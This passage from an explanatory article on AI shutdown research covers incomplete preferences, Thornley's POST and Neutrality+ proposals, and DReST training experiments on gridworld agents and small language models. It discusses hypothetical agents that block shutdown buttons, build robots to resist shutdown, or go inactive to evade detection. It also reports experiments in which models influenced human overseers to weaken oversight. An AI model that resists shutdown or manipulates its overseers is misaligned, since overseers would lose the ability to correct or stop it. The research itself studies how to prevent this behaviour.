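Wentworth also pictured the agent as two subagents, one that wants the button pressed and one that doesn't, and worried that they would strike a deal before the first choice. Petersen answered that his theorems concern a single agent. That agent would bind itself to such a deal only if it preferred the deal to what DSM already allows, and the theorems rule that out. He conceded that collusion would be the main initial obstacle to building an agent with gaps out of subagents.

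### The question they settled on

Wentworth asked about revealed preferences, the preferences one can infer from an agent's choices. A safe and useful agent should not spend resources to get its button pressed or to prevent that, but it should spend them to get better results within each case. So it will spend resources to move from A− to A, but not to move between either of them and B. Indifference can't explain this pattern, since an agent indifferent between A and B would spend a little to get B instead of A−. The behaviour Wentworth wanted therefore reveals a preferential gap.

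His main crux was whether a capable DSM agent in a rich environment would keep such a gap in its revealed preferences. Petersen warned that choices alone reveal little about preferences because they also depend on beliefs, which leaves "one equation in two unknowns". He saw his results as grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how an agent that followed both DSM and Thornley's conditions would behave.

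Petersen and Wentworth used "trammelling" for different things. In Petersen's sense, an agent is trammelled when options that were permissible stop being so. His theorems largely settle whether that happens, within their assumptions. Wentworth called an agent trammelled when it acts as if its preferences were complete, whatever else it was permitted to do. The theorems don't settle whether this happens, because DSM doesn't specify how the agent should choose among permissible options, and so allows a gap in revealed preferences without guaranteeing one. Petersen said that an agent for which X and Y are both permissible might always choose X, always choose Y, or switch back and forth. An agent that broke every tie by consulting one fixed utility function, consistent with its preferences, would obey DSM and behave exactly like an expected utility maximiser.

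In a later exchange, Thornley accepted that an agent that avoids money pumps acts within each one as if its preferences were complete. He doubted that this would do harm, since trammelling can turn a preferential gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. He also pointed out that an agent that reliably picks B over A− might still not pay to shift probability from A− to B, although one would expect it to pay if it really preferred B. Wentworth was by then "reasonably optimistic" that the problems could be overcome, but he maintained that a better decision rule would not automatically overcome them.

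### Leaving A to reach A+

Another critic in the same comments used the sweetening pump, in which an agent that holds A can reach A+ only by first moving to B, despite the gap between A and B. The critic's example was an AI that lets itself go inactive to avoid detection, having arranged to be reactivated under better conditions. The critic had hoped that an agent with gaps would only seek improvements among outcomes it could compare with its current one, and would never act to move itself into another class or to avoid being moved.

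Petersen replied that DSM permits the agent to end with either A+ or B. The critic answered that the first swap was still forced. The critic is right, because the prospect of A+ determines what the agent does at the first step. Any rule that prevents missed gains must have this effect.

How bad this is depends on what the letters stand for. DSM applies to whole plans, and B is only a stage on the way to A+. If the agent cares about the whole course of events, passing through B may change the value of the result, and the final outcome may no longer be comparable with A. Still, the case shows that a preferential gap between two situations isn't enough to keep an agent in its current one. The critic added that if an agent breaks ties in favour of outcomes like its starting point and its button has not been pressed, it will work towards the best such outcome it can foresee, and may prevent anyone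 from pressing the button along the way.

### Fitting a complete ranking to the choices

A third critic asked for a decision problem in which no agent with complete preferences would act as a DSM agent does. Petersen offered a pair of menus. The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and has preferential gaps between the A's and the B's. To make both A+ and B permissible on the first menu, a complete ranking must rank them equally. But since B+ ranks above B, it must then also rank above A+, so the ranking can't match the DSM agent's behavior on the second menu.

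| Menu | DSM permits | A complete ranking with A+ level with B permits |
|---|---|---|
| A+, A, B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | B+ only |

This shows that no complete ranking matches everything the agent is permitted to do, but one may still match what it actually does. If it chooses A+ from both menus, a ranking that puts the A's above the B's fits its choices. But if it chooses B from the first and A+ from the second, a complete ranking would need B to be at least as good as A+, and A+ at least as good as B+, which contradicts its preference for B+ over B. An agent that broke ties by tossing a fair coin would choose this way a quarter of the time. So some sequences of choices fit no complete ranking, unless the ranking may change between menus.

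The claim that the agent ends up acting as if its preferences were complete is more plausible within a single known tree. In Petersen's example, an agent first picks A or B+, then picks A+ or B, and keeps both items. DSM rules out only the pair A and B, because B+ and A+ together are better. No complete ranking that values the two items separately permits all three remaining pairs. Yet the agent ends up with only one pair, and an observer can always find a complete ranking that puts that pair at the top.

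Even this need not be an expected-utility ranking. The agent that judges results on two scales has no preference among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), so DSM permits it to choose (4, 4) if those are the only options. An expected utility maximiser that shared the agent's preferences, including those over lotteries, would have to give each scale a weight. If the weights add up to 1, either (10, 0) or (0, 10) is worth at least 5 and (4, 4) is worth only 4, so the maximiser would not choose (4, 4). The example depends on the agent being unable to toss a coin to choose between the first two results.

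The third critic accepted that incomplete preferences help predict what an agent will do, but not that they help in designing one. If a decision can always be explained afterwards as that of an agent with complete preferences, the critic wrote, "let's just build that complete agent". Elsewhere, another critic argued that one can construct, often trivially, a complete agent about as powerful as any capable agent with incomplete preferences, and that the complete agent will tend to be simpler and more natural.

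The claim about power is plausible. An agent with complete preferences can also avoid money pumps, and it doesn't need to remember what it turned down. But the two agents would not behave alike. To copy a DSM agent across many decisions, the designer might have to switch from one complete ranking to another, and an agent whose ranking keeps changing doesn't have complete preferences in the usual sense. Even if an equally capable alternative exists, that doesn't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences will lose them. It is more relevant to whether such an agent would arise at all, since if complete preferences are simpler, training may tend to produce them unless developers aim for something else.

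## Use in designing AI agents that accept shutdown, 2023 to 2026

The case for deliberately training preferential gaps into an AI agent rests on the shutdown problem. Thornley defines this as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. For example, an agent that earns money for its users can usually earn more if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the button.

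### Thornley's theorem

Thornley proved two results about this in a 2024 paper in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. In the first, an agent can leave its button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. If it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, it will reliably act to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed, it will try to cause the press. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions behind the result:

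- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It likes a lottery at least as much when the better prize becomes more likely.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between prizes it finds equally good.
- It predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

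Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarise the second result as showing that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. Thornley (2024), *The Shutdown Problem*, gives a simple version that shows why completeness matters. Let A+ and A be long trajectories, meaning courses of events in which shutdown comes late, and let B be a short one. A useful agent must prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, so suppose it prefers A+ to A. If its preferences are complete, it must have a preference between B and at least one of the others. If it is indifferent between A and B, it prefers A+ to B, which can give it a reason to delay shutdown. If it is indifferent between A+ and B, it prefers B to A, which can give it a reason to hasten shutdown.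 A useful agent needs many preferences like the one between A+ and A, so this problem will arise often.

An agent with a preferential gap between B and all the A's avoids the problem. It can prefer A+ to A while having no preference between B and either of them.

### Gaps between shutdown times

Thornley first called his solution the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and later the POST-Agents Proposal. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. It has two parts:

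1. Among trajectories of equal length, the agent has many preferences.
2. Between any two trajectories of different lengths, it has none.

The first part lets the agent be useful, and the second is meant to remove its reason to give anything up to change when it is shut down. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes paperclips can leave its shutdown button alone or give up one paperclip to block it.

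| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will block the shutdown button. But for any given shutdown time, it would make one more paperclip by leaving the button alone. Blocking gives a higher expected number of paperclips only because it makes late shutdown more likely, and an agent that satisfies POST doesn't prefer late shutdown to early shutdown.

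POST doesn't settle the choice by itself, because it compares trajectories and the agent is choosing between lotteries. Thornley therefore needed a second condition. In 2023 he worked with one called Timestep Near-Dominance. By the time of *The Shutdown Problem*, he was using Timestep Dominance, which requires the agent to prefer lottery X to lottery Y if:

- for every time at which shutdown might come, X gives at least as much expected utility as Y, given shutdown at that time; and
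- for some such time, X gives more.

Leaving the button alone meets both conditions in the example. Thornley argued that not resisting shutdown meets them in general, because resistance always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. He proposed training agents on Timestep Dominance directly, and expected agents that already satisfied POST to learn it more easily.

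### From POST to Neutrality+

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, last revised July 2026), Thornley instead derives a similar condition from POST and some assumptions about competent agents. He first extends POST to lotteries, using three further conditions to derive that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory-lengths, even if the probabilities differ. One of the three conditions is Negative Dominance, which incomplete preferences generally can't satisfy alongside the independence axiom.

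He then assumes that an agent with no preference between several results will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. His example is an ice cream shop that gives away a flavour chosen by a spinning wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not bribe the server to bias the wheel, and this seems equally true whether the customer is indifferent or has preferential gaps.

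Together these give Neutrality. The agent reliably chooses X over Y if X and Y are same-length lotteries, the agent likes X at least as much as Y given each possible length, and it prefers X given at least one. To get from Neutrality to accepting shutdown, Thornley adds two more conditions:

- **Resisting Shutdown is Costly:** for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that Neutrality favours.
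- **Maximality:** the agent chooses at random among the lotteries to which it prefers no other.

The agent therefore never resists shutdown when resistance is costly in this sense. His version of Maximality also specifies how to break ties, which DSM leaves open.

An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown chooses between them at random, but Thornley argues that this need not lead it to resist shutdown half the time. On Thornley's account, a competent agent never gives any trajectory-length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could change that probability. Allowing and resisting shutdown are therefore same-length lotteries, and Neutrality applies to the choice between them. The safety argument thus depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences, and it would no longer apply if the agent became certain that resistance would rule out early shutdown.

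Thornley also discusses cases where resisting shutdown isn't costly in his sense. An agent may block its only shutdown button by accident, because the best site for its paperclip factory is on top of the button. Or it may think that resisting and surviving would show that it is powerful and can expect to make many more paperclips. In the second case, Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent resists or allows shutdown. Thornley thinks such an agent would put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power.

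Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open too. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early, the second if it comes late. To decide such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, for same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths. The agent reliably chooses X over Y whenever

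Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where uᵢ(Xᵢ) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length i. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out. If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, the quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The derivation assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any one length satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including Completeness. It also assumes transitivity and a weak form of independence. Developers can set how much a dollar counts at each length by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable lotteries, which lets them make it act as if early shutdown had any fixed probability they choose. The agent then behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it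 can't affect when it shuts down, although its actual beliefs may be accurate.

### What Petersen's theorems add

Petersen's theorems answer the objection that an agent with preferential gaps must be incompetent because it is vulnerable to money pumps. *The Shutdown Problem* relies on this answer when it describes gaps as "maintainable". The bound on trammelling also suits POST. If the agent can compare all trajectories of the same length and none of different lengths, each length forms its own comparability class, and only the best trajectories of each length are certain to stay open. A useful agent should choose among exactly these, so it loses nothing if it can't take a mediocre one.

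These guarantees concern choices between definite trajectories, though, while the safety argument concerns lotteries. In 2023 Petersen left open how DSM and Thornley's conditions would work together, and Thornley reports some progress since then. In unpublished work, Petersen derives Neutrality in another way, from POST and a condition called Comparability Class Dominance, which says roughly that the agent prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y given each comparability class and prefers X given some class. As Thornley describes it, however, the derivation concerns single choices between lotteries and does not involve DSM.

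Petersen's results for chance events, as they stand, don't cover the neutral agents that Thornley wants to build. For those results, Petersen assumes an agent that compares plans by their expected value on several utility functions. Such an agent satisfies the independence axiom, meaning that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative prize is the same. Thornley shows in a footnote that neutral agents violate this axiom.

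Suppose an agent will soon learn whether it can earn an extra $3 by running longer. Before it finds out, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. If shutdown comes early, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. But the robot makes good news more common among the cases where shutdown comes late, which raises expected earnings in those cases from $2.50 to about $3.33. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the robot if it is free. Yet once the news arrived, the agent would not pay to resist shutdown itself. Petersen's theorems rule out this kind of conflict between earlier plans and later choices for his own agents.

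Thornley answers that such precommitments cost something. An agent that follows Neutrality+ would not build the robot if it cost $1, though on his figures it would if the robot cost less than about 42 cents. He adds that a neutral agent won't use extra resources to hide what it is doing, so people are likely to notice and can shut it down.

The 2025 paper answers the money-pump argument for Completeness by appealing to resolute choice. Its main text doesn't discuss trammelling, but one of its results is relevant to it. Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over same-length lotteries, and Thornley argues that a competent agent in use will face no other kind. If so, the agent would have no preferential gaps among its actual options for repeated choice to remove. Thornley says the gaps play a "vital but indirect role". Developers instil them during training, and they later lead the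 agent to ignore the probabilities of different shutdown times.

In a sense, this concedes Wentworth's point that the agent will act as if its preferences were complete. But the danger he described came from a complete ranking that favours late shutdown, and a ranking that satisfies Neutrality+ gives no weight to making late shutdown more likely. Safety then depends on whether training can produce that ranking and whether the agent will keep it. Because neutral agents violate independence, they face a different kind of money pump, and Thornley acknowledges that this might lead them to change their own preferences. He expects such changes to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy to notice.

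### Training agents to choose shutdown times at random

Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. Developers can therefore train an agent to lack a preference between trajectory lengths by training it to choose between them at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward function for this purpose, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

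The agent goes through the same situation many times without remembering its earlier attempts. It earns a reward for doing well, but the reward shrinks if it has often chosen the same trajectory length before. Without memory, it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to pick one at random and then do as well as possible within it.

The researchers tested DReST in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves around to collect coins. The agent shuts down after a fixed number of steps unless it reaches a button that delays shutdown. They scored agents on two measures:

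- **Neutrality** is −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l. With two possible lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always picks the same one to 1 for an even split.
- **Usefulness** is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available within the length it chose.

Thornley and colleagues' simple agents learned to do well on both, but each trained in a single gridworld, so it was unclear whether the behaviour would carry over to new ones. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this with neural networks in gridworlds that the agents had not seen in training. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with a default reward for collecting coins. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model,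 on written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values.

| Agent and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama, default | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The DReST agents in the gridworlds were more useful than the default agents on the test set, though less useful on the training set. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

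In the reported choices, the DReST version of the language model chose the best short trajectory 564 times and the best long one 436 times, and never chose an inferior option. The long trajectory always offered more coins, by an amount that varied between prompts. An indifferent agent would have responded to these differences, so the near-even split looks more like a preferential gap.

The evidence about resisting shutdown is weaker. In 100 further prompts, the model could influence a human overseer, which would raise its expected reward but reduce human oversight. The default model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. A neutral model would never do so. A model that had learned to answer two-option questions at random would do so about 50% of the time, so this test can't distinguish the DReST model from one that answers at random.

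In later experiments, the same group trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on choices between definite trajectories, then tested them on lotteries in which they could give something up to delay shutdown. After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Random answering would have pushed both towards 0.5, so the declines support Thornley's prediction that training for POST also encourages Neutrality. The effect was less precise in Llama, which also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its results at every trajectory length. Neutrality doesn't forbid influencing shutdown in that case.

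These tasks are short and simple, and the models are small. Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST on agents that carry out longer tasks on computers. They also note that their usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness because it doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a length at which few coins are available.

### Does the approach cost too much performance?

Thorstad's main criticism of POST, published in June 2026, concerns this difference. In one of his gridworlds, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. A standard agent learns to press it and collects both coins. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, but both get the maximum usefulness score. If the longer run offered a thousand coins, the DReST agent would still give them up half the time. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a high "safety tax".

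Thornley's earlier work contains a partial answer. The gridworld agents choose between definite trajectory lengths, while a deployed agent would choose between lotteries and could still make long-term investments under Neutrality+. But the problem remains in one of Thornley's own examples, where an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards, and the chance of that is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing pays $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late.

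*The Shutdown Problem* argues that any agent that accepts shutdown must be reckless in this way. Suppose the agent can instead earn $2 and probably face shutdown, or earn $1 and disable the button. The payoffs and probabilities have the same structure as in the first case, so an agent that cares only about money and shutdown times must treat the two choices alike. If it works rather than steals, it will also disable the button. Thornley proposes shutting the reckless agent down and retraining it to care about not stealing, which is possible because it doesn't resist.

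This is a good reply to the charge that the cost is avoidable for agents that care only about money and shutdown times. Thorstad also questions whether agents have to care only about these things. The sixth assumption of Thornley's theorem is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad argues that an agent that cared about human wishes would mind tampering with it after being asked to shut down. It might also take the request as a sign that continuing would be harmful. Developers might then get an agent that accepts shutdown without making it neutral about when shutdown comes.

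Benavoli and colleagues also propose making the agent care directly about shutdown instructions. They give these instructions absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so no gain on those tasks could justify evading one. They acknowledge that this is hard to teach an agent from data about people's preferences.

Thornley objects to relying on an aversion to tampering because training may not instil it reliably. Developers might fail to notice some forms of tampering, or the agent might learn to avoid only the forms they penalised. He thinks POST is easier to train because it is a simple condition and developers can easily see which trajectory-length an agent chose. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and alternative conditions carry over to new situations.
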